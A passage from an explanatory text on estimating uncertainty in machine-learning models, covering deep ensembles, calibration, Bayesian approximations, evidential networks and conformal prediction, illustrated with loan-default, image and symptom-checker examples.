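The right-hand side is the average divergence of the members from their mean. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. It is called mutual information because it is also how much, on average, knowing which member made the prediction would reduce uncertainty about the predicted class. Researchers commonly read the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and this divergence as epistemic uncertainty.

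Suppose a lender has five default models and scores three applicants:

| Default risk from the five models | Average risk | Total entropy (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The first two applicants have the same average risk, so a single model that gave each of them 50% would not distinguish them. The models all predict about 50% for the first applicant, which indicates that the file doesn't contain enough information to predict the outcome, so the lender needs to know more about the person. Their predictions for the second applicant conflict even though they use the same file, and more records of similar borrowers might resolve the conflict.

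At an average risk of 50%, the lender would refuse both applicants anyway. Disagreement is more useful near the threshold, which was 10% with the earlier payoffs. If four models give a risk of 2% and the fifth gives 32%, the average is 8% and the loan looks profitable. A single model's estimate of 8% would lead to the same approval, but the ensemble also shows that one estimate is more than three times the threshold, which is a reason to send the file to an underwriter.

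Disagreement measures how far the models' predictions are from each other, so it can't reveal an error that all five share. If the true risk for applicants like the third is 15% instead of 2%, the lender loses money on them, but the entropy figures are the same.

### Why separately trained networks differ

Training a network is like walking downhill from a random point in a landscape. Each point is one setting of all the network's weights, and its height is the training penalty. The landscape has many low regions, so different starting points can lead to different networks that fit the training data about equally well.

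*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) tested this account on image classifiers. Networks trained from different starting points reached similar accuracy with almost unrelated weights and often disagreed about the same image. Copies saved at different stages of one training run made much more similar predictions, as did variants made by perturbing a finished network's weights, even by large amounts.

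The contrast was clearest on unfamiliar images, when the researchers tested networks trained on animals and vehicles with photographs of house numbers. Disagreement, measured by a divergence much like the one above, was 0.384 between separate runs, 0.153 between stages of one run, and 0.034 to 0.155 among perturbed variants. This helps explain why deep ensembles had outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in earlier benchmarks, since many of those methods search only near one solution.

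Separate runs still share many of their mistakes. If two networks each classify 90% of images correctly in a ten-class task and their errors are independent, they should disagree on about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues found that real networks disagreed less often than that.

Such overlap limits what extra members can achieve. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

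σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].

With a correlation of 0.5, five members cut the variance by 40% and ten cut it by 45%, but no number of members can cut it by more than half. The remaining error comes from whatever the members have in common. A lender's five networks start from different random weights, but they all learn from the same loan records, which contain the same mistakes and lack the same rejected applicants.

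### What averaging does to calibration

Averaging the members' predictions guarantees a Brier score no worse than the members' average score, but the ensemble can still do worse than its best member. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) show in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that the Brier score of the average prediction equals the members' average Brier score minus the variance of their predictions. In the second row of the table, the five models have an average Brier score of 0.378 whether the borrower repays or defaults. Their average prediction of 50% scores 0.25, and the difference, 0.128, is the variance.

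Averaging members' predictions is not guaranteed to improve calibration. It pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle, which improves calibration if the members are overconfident but worsens it if they are not. Rahaman and Thiery (2020) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* that, for two-class tasks, averaging perfectly calibrated models produces an underconfident one unless the models are identical, and that the underconfidence grows as the models disagree more.

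They observed the same problem in networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On CIFAR-100, averaging twenty dropout samples of such a network raised the ECE from 4.9% to 9.1%. The newer image networks that Hekler and colleagues found underconfident would probably also become more underconfident in an ensemble.

The remedy is to recalibrate the ensemble as a whole. If engineers calibrate each member separately, averaging their predictions makes the ensemble underconfident again. Rahaman and Thiery therefore average first and then fit one temperature to the averaged prediction, which could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble when training data were scarce. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that applying one shared temperature to all members before averaging worked about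 as well, provided engineers chose that temperature for the whole ensemble's performance.

Recalibration also changes how ensembles compare with other methods. If a single network is overconfident, averaging several networks may help partly by lowering confidence, which temperature scaling can do with very little computation. To separate out this effect, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, compared methods only after giving each its best temperature. Much of the advantage of dropout and several other approximate Bayesian methods over ordinary single networks then disappeared.

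Ashukha and colleagues compared deep ensembles, which combine separately trained networks, with rival methods. Many of the rivals needed dozens of predictions per case to match an ensemble of a few networks. This is the best evidence that ensembles do more than lower confidence. The comparison used images similar to the training data, so it doesn't show how ensembles behave when the data change.

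On ImageNet, the researchers ran one network on several randomly cropped and flipped copies of an image and averaged the results. After temperature scaling, this performed about as well as a plain deep ensemble that made the same number of predictions, and it required much less training. Cropping a photograph rarely changes what it shows, but a loan file has no obvious equivalent, since altering an applicant's income or debts can change the correct prediction.

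### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe and colleagues raised a more basic challenge to ensembles by comparing an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network of a related design. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, and 0.210 on a newer, harder set collected in the same way. The two approaches also tended to improve predictions on the same images. Their gains over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

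They also tested whether disagreement between members helps identify unfamiliar data. Members disagreed more on such data, but each member was also less certain on its own. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. Disagreement therefore added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar, and the researchers advise caution in treating it as a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty.

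Ensembles also did not hold up unusually well under distribution shift. Across large collections of image models, how well a single network performed on ordinary test data largely predicted how well it performed on shifted data. Ensembles followed the same pattern, even when their members had different designs.

These results show that a larger network can replace an ensemble, but Abe and colleagues concede that matching an ensemble with a single network is not always straightforward. They still call ensembling a reliable way to improve performance. A lender with a working loan-default model, for example, can train four more copies without redesigning anything. The experiments do not cover ensembles of decision trees, which are common for tabular data, and the researchers warn against extending their conclusions to them.

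Specialists still rate ensembles highly. In a 2026 survey, four years after this challenge, Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard, though they also give some single-network methods top ratings for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These ratings summarise research based largely on image benchmarks.

A test closer to a consumer product produced no clear winner. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, including deep ensembles, for detecting an irregular heartbeat and estimating blood pressure from the kind of pulse signal that smartwatches record. The best method depended on the task, how the method expressed uncertainty and how reliability was measured. Deep ensembles are a strong default when a company can afford them, but it should first compare them with a recalibrated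 single network on its own data.

### Cheaper ensembles and near-identical members

Several methods try to get the benefits of an ensemble without training and storing M full networks. Their members share parts of the network or its training, which can make them more alike.

BatchEnsemble stores one shared table of weights for each layer. Each member has two lists of multipliers, one for the table's rows and one for its columns, and multiplies each shared weight by the values for its row and column. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate networks need 5 million weights, while a five-member BatchEnsemble needs 1 million weights plus 10,000 multipliers. Its members can also make their predictions in one pass.

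*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a single network, dropout and a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, and on versions of the same images heavily corrupted with effects such as noise and blur.

| Method | ECE, ordinary images | Disagreement, ordinary images | ECE, corrupted images | Disagreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3.4% | – | 32.3% | – |
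| BatchEnsemble | 3.2% | 0.002 | 30.8% | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1% | 0.022 | 25.1% | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.7% | 0.037 | 20.6% | 0.176 |

*Results from Zamyatin and colleagues, averaged over five runs. Higher disagreement means that the members' predictions differ more.*

BatchEnsemble was barely better calibrated than a single network, and its members hardly disagreed even on badly damaged images. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, its members had nearly identical weights and almost always predicted the same class. A lender that took this agreement as confirmation would in effect be counting one model several times.

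The original BatchEnsemble study reported better results. The researchers used a smaller network and much shorter training, and they attribute most of the difference to scale. Their finding may not hold for larger networks, but it shows that the number of members in an ensemble doesn't reliably indicate how diverse they are. A company should therefore measure how often an ensemble's members disagree before relying on their agreement.

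The deep ensemble's own results are also a warning. On corrupted images it was right only 57.5% of the time, and its ECE was still above 20%. Its members disagreed more than on ordinary images, but not nearly enough to bring its confidence into line with its accuracy. (The comparison didn't include a single network with temperature scaling, which might have narrowed the gap on ordinary images.)

Snapshot ensembles save training time by taking all their members from one training run. Engineers repeatedly raise and lower the step size and save a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. The larger steps can move the weights from one region of low loss to another. In the comparison by Ashukha and colleagues, snapshots came closest to deep ensembles on the two CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet their gains soon levelled off. Snapshots don't reduce computation when the model is in use, because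 every saved copy still has to make its own prediction.

A shared backbone also reduces the computation an ensemble needs. One large network processes the input, and several small final layers each turn the result into a prediction. If the backbone discards a detail about an applicant's income, none of the final layers can recover it, because they all receive the same processed input. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from members that are complete networks and occupy different low regions of the loss landscape.

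Disagreement can also disappear when the members are large networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, first demonstrated this with groups of networks. Suppose two groups each contain one network that predicts a 10% risk of default and another that predicts 90%. Both groups average 50%, so comparing the groups shows no disagreement, even though the networks within each group disagree sharply. As groups grow, their averages converge and the disagreement between them falls toward zero. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image networks. As he put more of them in each group, disagreement between groups became a slightly worse way to detect unfamiliar images.

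Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside wide networks, whose layers combine many internal signals. In a test on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less with each other, although their accuracy stayed about the same. They also detected unfamiliar images slightly better, so their disagreement was still useful as a warning. Internal averaging might explain the lower disagreement, but Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible. Even so, a low disagreement score from large networks may partly reflect their size, and a threshold chosen for small networks may not suit them.

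### When different language models make the same mistake

Few people can train five copies of a chatbot, but anyone can ask several companies' chatbots the same question. These chatbots differ in design, training and ownership, so they seem more independent than the members of a deep ensemble. But they probably share much of their training text, so all of them could repeat a widespread error about pension rules.

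*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the errors of more than 350 language models overlap, using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing independently and evenly among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

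A high rate of matching errors does not prove that models share a flaw, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The agreement misleads users whatever its cause. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. It too found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. It also found that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves, which is a problem for any system that uses one chatbot to check another. Both studies predate the current models, so their exact figures may no longer apply.

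This overlap can weaken a panel. Suppose, for comparison, that two chatbots each get 10% of four-option tax questions wrong and their errors are independent. Both would be wrong on 1% of questions, and they would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. Both would be right on 81%, so when they agree, they would be wrong about 0.4% of the time.

Suppose half of each chatbot's mistakes fall on questions the other also gets wrong, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They then agree on a wrong answer for 3% of questions and on the right one for 85%, so the chance of error when they agree is 3.4%, more than eight times as high as it would be if their errors were independent. Comparing their answers would miss 30% of the first chatbot's mistakes, compared with about 3% if errors were independent. The 50% overlap is an assumption, and consumers' open-ended questions are harder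 to score than multiple-choice ones.

Agreement still lowers the chance of error in this example, from 10% to 3.4%, so asking a second chatbot is worthwhile. Disagreement is more useful, because the user then knows that at least one answer is wrong. When chatbots agree about a pension or a tax deadline, the scheme's documents or the tax authority's website are a better next check than a third chatbot, because they don't depend on what the models learned.

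## How do Bayesian approximations estimate uncertainty, and how faithful are they?

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of a few networks equally. Bayesian methods aim to average predictions over every possible setting of a network's weights, in proportion to how plausible each setting is given the training data. Nobody can compute this average for a large network, so engineers use approximations, which tend to introduce different errors.

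### The average that nobody can compute

The average is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is a new applicant's file, y is a possible outcome such as default, D is the training data and w is one complete setting of the network's weights. The term p(y | x, w) is the probability the network assigns to y with those weights. The posterior, p(w | D), is how plausible those weights are given the data. The integral adds up the product of these two terms over all settings of the weights.

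Suppose only three settings were possible, with posterior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. For one applicant, they predict default risks of 2%, 10% and 50% respectively. The posterior predictive would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. Ordinary training keeps only one setting, roughly the most plausible, so it would give an estimate of 2%. A lender using the earlier threshold of 10% would approve the loan based on the single estimate but refuse it based on the average.

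Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The prior, p(w), is the plausibility of a setting before anyone has seen the data. Engineers usually choose a normal distribution centred on zero, which has the same effect as weight decay. The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting by running the network on the training data. The denominator, p(D), is the sum of the numerators for all settings. A network with a million weights and only ten possible values for each would have 10 to the power of 1,000,000 settings to add up. No formula gives the sum directly, because the weights act through many non-linear layers.

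*Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes two ways to approximate the posterior over a network's weights without computing the denominator in Bayes' rule. Sampling methods move through the space of weights and need only the numerator. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

### Variational inference

The simpler distribution, q, usually gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others. Engineers adjust the means and spreads to minimise

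KL(q ‖ prior) − E[log p(D | w)],

where E is the average over settings drawn from q. The first term is a divergence that penalises q for moving away from the prior, and the second rewards settings that predict the training data well. This total differs from the divergence between q and the true posterior only by log p(D), which doesn't depend on q. Minimising it therefore brings q as close to the posterior as its simple form allows, without anyone having to compute p(D). For a new case, engineers draw several settings from q and average their predictions. The method doubles the number of values to train and slows both training and prediction.

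Variational inference usually reports too little uncertainty. The divergence it minimises strongly penalises the approximation q for including weight settings that are very unlikely under the posterior, but only weakly penalises it for missing likely ones, so q tends to concentrate around one solution. Treating the weights as independent narrows q further. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in a normal posterior, the best independent approximation gives each only 44% of its true standard deviation.

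### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Train the network with dropout, switching off each unit with a fixed probability, such as 10%.
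2. For a new case, switch off a fresh random selection of units.
3. Run the network and record its prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 T times.
5. Average the T predictions to get the forecast.
6. Use their spread as the measure of uncertainty. For a numerical target, add a constant for noise in the data.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" showed that training with dropout amounts to a form of variational inference, in which the approximate posterior is a distribution over weight matrices whose columns are randomly set to zero. To estimate uncertainty, a company runs the network several times on the same input with dropout left on and measures how much the predictions vary. It doesn't need to retrain a network that already uses dropout, and it can run the predictions in parallel.

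In one test of Monte Carlo dropout, networks trained on records of atmospheric carbon dioxide predicted values for dates far outside those records. The ordinary network gave an absurd value with high confidence. The network using Monte Carlo dropout also gave an absurd value, but with wide uncertainty.

Later evidence is less favourable. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted small networks to 15, 50 or 150 points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle. They compared dropout with a carefully sampled Bayesian neural network and with a Gaussian process, a model that puts probabilities directly on curves instead of on weights. Both comparison models' uncertainty grew inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout's stayed almost flat. In a two-dimensional version, dropout's uncertainty was no higher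 inside an unseen region, where its errors were large, than outside it. Combining dropout networks trained from different starting points made the uncertainty grow in the right places, but this is an ensemble and requires training and running several networks.

These were toy problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method would take more experiments. But the training objective also gives reason to doubt the method. Doubling the number of similar loan records barely changes the average penalty that training minimises. If the dropout rate and weight decay stay the same, so does the trained network, and the spread of its predictions hardly shrinks, whereas a true posterior would narrow with more evidence. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) likewise found that dropout's uncertainty depended heavily on the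 dropout rate and the length of training, and that it was consistently poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive signals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits change linearly with the input. If an input keeps moving in one direction, it eventually stays in one region. From there, the gap between the logits normally keeps growing with distance, so softmax pushes the top probability toward 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction under a very weak condition.

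Suppose a lender's simplified model has income as its only input, and the logit for repayment is 1 plus 0.2 for every £10,000 of income. An applicant who earns £50,000 has a logit of 2 and an 88% chance of repaying. At £500,000 the logit is 11 and the probability is 99.998%, even if the lender has no records of anyone with such an income. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers this only to 99.6%, and the probability still approaches 100% as income rises further. The high estimate could be right, since rich borrowers may well be safe, but without such records the lender has no evidence for it.

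The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. It doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, and a lender could likewise bound incomes by capping extreme values. For images, Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign equal probability to every class when given random noise, which also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs.

### Laplace approximations and the Bayesian last layer

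The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. Engineers measure how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights, then fit a normal distribution centered on those weights. The distribution is narrow where the loss rises steeply, because the data constrain the weights tightly there, and wide where the loss is flat. The curvature matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries, so engineers simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer.

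In a two-class task, a standard formula then gives the corrected logit:

z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

Here m is the original logit and v is its variance under the uncertain weights. In effect, this is temperature scaling with a different temperature for each case. An applicant with a repayment logit of 3 has a 4.7% risk of default. If v is 10, the corrected logit is 1.35 and the risk becomes 21%. The correction never moves a prediction across 50%, so the predicted class stays the same, but it can move the risk across a lender's threshold of 10%.

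In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that modelling uncertainty in only the last layer is enough to keep two-class confidence below a fixed limit far from the data. The logit still grows in proportion to distance, but so does its standard deviation, so their ratio levels off.

One of their experiments used a network that distinguished two easily confused classes of photographs. On random noise scaled up a hundredfold, the ordinary network's average confidence was 98.9%, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 97.6%. A Laplace last layer lowered it to 50.6%, close to the 50% of a random guess. The Laplace layer also lowered confidence on ordinary test photographs, from 96.3% to 76.4%, so a lender that used it would need to check for underconfidence.

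The proof doesn't cover tasks with more classes, where the results were mixed. For a ten-class digit network, the Laplace last layer still gave 99.9% confidence on noise far from the training data, while a version covering all the layers gave 55.6%. But the last-layer version was much faster, taking 1.7 seconds to make predictions on one set of test photographs, compared with 151 seconds for the all-layer version and 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network.

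A limit below 100% can still be too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a sequel by the same researchers, adds a component that makes the variance grow with the cube of distance instead of its square. The standard deviation then grows faster than the logit, so confidence falls to 50%.

### SWAG and distance-aware models

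SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) fits a normal distribution to weights saved during training. Engineers keep the training steps fairly large near the end, save the weights at intervals and compute their mean and spread. They then sample weights from this distribution and average the predictions. SWAG needs only one training run but several predictions for each new case. The saved weights all lie around one solution, so Gillis and Trappenberg rate SWAG well for calibration on familiar data but poorly for detecting unfamiliar cases. Training several times and combining the SWAG distributions closes much of the gap with deep ensembles.

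SWAG and Laplace both start from what an ordinary network has learned. A Bayesian last layer can't recover warning signs that the earlier layers discarded, and neither can the final layers of an ensemble with a shared backbone.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to prevent this. Each block of the network adds a correction to its input, and SNGP limits the correction's size so that it can't cancel the differences between two cases. Applicants whose files differ greatly then stay far apart in the network's internal representation. The last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training cases.

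SNGP requires training a specially designed network, but each prediction takes little more than one pass. Gillis and Trappenberg report that it matches deep ensembles on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Related models measure an input's distance to a typical example of each class, or how densely the training cases fill the feature space around it. All of them depend on a single learned set of features, and the survey warns that the reliability of these single-pass estimates is sensitive to the network's design and training.

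### How close are the cheap methods to the real average?

A method can score well on benchmarks without closely approximating the posterior predictive. To test approximations directly, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) built a reference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* This method treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior, and saves that position at intervals. If the method runs long enough, the particle visits weight settings in proportion to their plausibility under the posterior.

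Three independent runs on 512 specialised processors sampled a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They produced 720 sets of weights and used as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. By a standard check, the runs agreed closely on 91% of predicted probabilities, but some individual weights hadn't settled, so the reference is only nearly exact.

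| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Same top class as reference | Average gap in probabilities | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact sampling | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Noisy training steps (SGLD) | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |

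*Results from Izmailov and colleagues. The two middle columns concern ordinary images. The gap is half the sum of the absolute differences across classes. The first row compares one sampling run with the other two. SGLD is a cheap sampling method that adds random noise to ordinary training steps.*

Variational inference chose a different top class from the reference on about 11% of images, compared with 8.5% for the deep ensemble. The ensemble was therefore the better Bayesian approximation of the two, though its inventors did not design it as one. The comparison did not include Monte Carlo dropout or Laplace approximations, so how closely they match the reference on this task is unknown.

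The last column is surprising because near-exact sampling was the most accurate method on ordinary images but the least accurate on corrupted ones. It was still slightly better than the ensemble at using confidence to separate images of familiar classes from images of unfamiliar ones.

A follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), traced the weakness to weights that the training data never constrain. In a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights attached to them don't affect any training prediction and their posterior is identical to the prior. Each sampled network therefore has random weights there, which distort the prediction when noise lights up the corners of a new image. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the unused weights to zero, so a single network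 ignores the corners. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and a single network 69%.

Loan data could cause the same problem if a form has a field for payment holidays that was zero for every past borrower, and then a new scheme lets people take them. A faithful Bayesian network would multiply the new entries by random weights. The same problem arises when any fixed linear relationship among the inputs breaks, such as a total that had always equaled the sum of two other fields. A more exact calculation can't make up for a prior that works poorly outside the training data. The researchers propose a prior that keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training data don't vary.

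### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs its uncertainty directly, in one pass. It gives each class an amount of evidence, much like a count of past cases, rather than a single probability. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Suppose a network gives one applicant 1 unit of evidence for repayment and 1 for default, and gives another 49 and 49. Both have a predicted default risk of 50%, but the second applicant's larger total indicates much less epistemic uncertainty.

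The main objection is that training doesn't teach the network how much evidence it has. A common penalty is the expected squared error. With two classes it is

(y − m)² + m(1 − m)/(S + 1),

where y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, m is the predicted risk, and S is the total evidence plus 2. The last term always shrinks as S grows. With m at 50%, it is 0.05 for the first applicant and 0.0025 for the second. The network can thus lower its penalty by claiming more evidence, however few similar borrowers it has learned from. Engineers add another penalty, a regulariser, to hold the total down, and its strength then helps set the reported uncertainty. This fits the weaknesses that Gillis and Trappenberg list, which are sensitivity to the regulariser, a scale of evidence that is hard to calibrate, and overconfidence far from the data.

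Defenders of the approach have responded by giving the network more information, since labels alone are not enough. Prior networks also train on deliberately unfamiliar examples, for which the correct output is low evidence. This works only to the extent that those examples resemble the unfamiliar cases that arrive later. Posterior networks don't need such examples because they estimate how common a case's internal features are in the training data and lower the evidence when those features are rare. That depends on a good density estimate, and Hein and colleagues cite reports that density models can rate unfamiliar inputs as highly likely. Posterior networks estimate density from features instead of raw inputs, so the objection is weaker against them but still worth testing.

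### Can aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty be separated?

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is useful in practice because more records can reduce only the epistemic part. Bench and colleagues note that a good estimate of aleatoric uncertainty could show whether a prediction task is feasible.

As Gillis and Trappenberg point out, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention. If a lender adds employment history to its files, some of what looked like chance becomes predictable. The split may also depend on the choice of prior, even when the total uncertainty is right. For some photographs, some of the networks that Izmailov and colleagues sampled gave the true class a probability near 1, while others gave it a probability near 0. The researchers suspect that a broad prior favours such extreme networks, whose average can still be well calibrated.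 The entropy decomposition would label nearly all the uncertainty in that average epistemic, even if the photograph were blurred.

Researchers also disagree about whether the split matters for decisions. Djupskås and colleagues cite an argument that total uncertainty about the objective matters more. This is correct for a single loan, because the expected profit in the earlier example, 10 − 100p, depends only on the average risk p.

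Across a thousand loans to similar borrowers, ordinary bad luck tends to average out, but epistemic errors affect many customers at once. If the risk of default is known to be 8%, about 80 borrowers default and the lender earns about 2,000. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the true risk is 2% for all of them and a 20% chance that it is 32%. The average risk is still 8% and the expected profit is still 2,000, but the lender will either gain about 8,000 or lose about 22,000. In the bad case, about 320 people default.

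A split that depends on modelling choices is therefore still useful for deciding which data to collect or how many similar loans to risk, but it doesn't justify telling a customer that a certain share of their risk is irreducible.

### Where Bayesian methods do best

The case for Bayesian approximations is strongest when data are scarce and the network is small enough to sample properly. Izmailov and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on five small datasets, including house prices and the strength of concrete. Near-exact sampling matched or beat every alternative on log-likelihood, which is the log loss with its sign reversed. On house prices, two methods that need less computation, including SWAG, had slightly smaller average errors. The 2025 experiments by Djupskås and colleagues also support this case, since the sampled network detected the gap in data sets as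 small as 15 points. A lender with a few hundred records of a new product is closer to these conditions than to those of a large image model.

Sequential decisions are another good use. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan, so it can repeat a mistaken refusal indefinitely. Thompson sampling addresses this by drawing one setting of the weights from the posterior for each decision and acting as if it were true. In the example with risks of 2% and 32%, the lender would approve 80% of such applicants at first. As repayments and defaults came in, the posterior would shift toward the true risk and the experiments would gradually stop. Gal and Ghahramani proposed using dropout for this purpose and expected it to speed up learning. But if dropout's spread doesn't shrink as data accumulate, the experiments may never stop, and some borrowers would keep getting loans they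 can't repay.

For large language models, Bayesian approximations are attractive when they cover only a small part of the network. A firm that customises such a model often leaves its original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical adapter has about 65,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. A Laplace or variational approximation is therefore practical over the adapter but not over the whole model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) cite evidence that only part of a network needs to be random to give useful uncertainty estimates. They also describe the epinet, a small network attached to a larger one to estimate epistemic uncertainty with little compute.

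Estimating uncertainty only in an adapter's weights can show that a bank had few examples for training its chatbot on a new mortgage. But this leaves out uncertainty in the base model's original weights, so if that model learned a false rule about pensions, the chatbot could repeat it with every sampled adapter.

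## What do prediction sets and abstention guarantee?

A bank can't easily check how close an approximate posterior is to the true one, so outcomes that a Bayesian model gives a 90% probability may not occur 90% of the time. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by turning any model's scores, however poor, into sets of answers that contain the true one at a rate the bank chooses. With abstention, the system gives an automatic answer only when its confidence is high and usually refers the other cases to a person.

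### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose a symptom checker assigns probabilities to possible causes of a cough, and the company wants to show each patient a list that includes the true cause 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

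1. Hold out labelled cases that the model did not train on, here 99 past patients with a confirmed diagnosis.
2. Score each case by how badly the model did. A simple score is 1 minus the probability it gave to the true cause, so a patient whose true cause got 70% scores 0.30.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of held-out cases and α is the error rate the company accepts. With 99 cases and α = 0.10 the position is 100 × 0.90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
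4. For a new patient, list every cause whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the list includes every cause with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 80% for a cold, 12% for flu and 8% for asthma, the list contains only a cold. If those probabilities are 45%, 35% and 20%, it contains all three.

The theorem guarantees that the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. It assumes only that the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If there are no ties, the new patient's score for the true cause is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the other 99 scores. The set contains the true cause whenever that score is among the 90 smallest, which has a 90% chance of happening.

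This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated. A bad model still reaches 90%, but with longer lists. If its scores were random noise, each list would be a random selection of causes, long enough to include the right one 90% of the time.

The method also works for numerical predictions, using the size of the error as the score. If the 90th smallest error of a home-valuation model is £30,000, every valuation gets a range of £30,000 either side, whether the home is a standard flat or an unusual farmhouse. To let the width vary, engineers can divide each error by an estimate of uncertainty, such as the disagreement within an ensemble or the spread from Monte Carlo dropout. This corrects the scale of those estimates, but the range for the farmhouse will still be too narrow if the ensemble's members agree on a wrong price. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer to train the model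 to predict a low and a high percentile, then widen or narrow that range by a fixed amount.

### A guarantee about an average

The 90% is an average over both customers and possible sets of held-out cases, but a company usually has only one such set. If its 99 patients happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low for later patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the resulting coverage, the share of future prediction sets that contain the true answer. With 99 cases and a 90% target, coverage has a mean of 90%, a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and a 46% chance of being below 90%. With 1,000 cases, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

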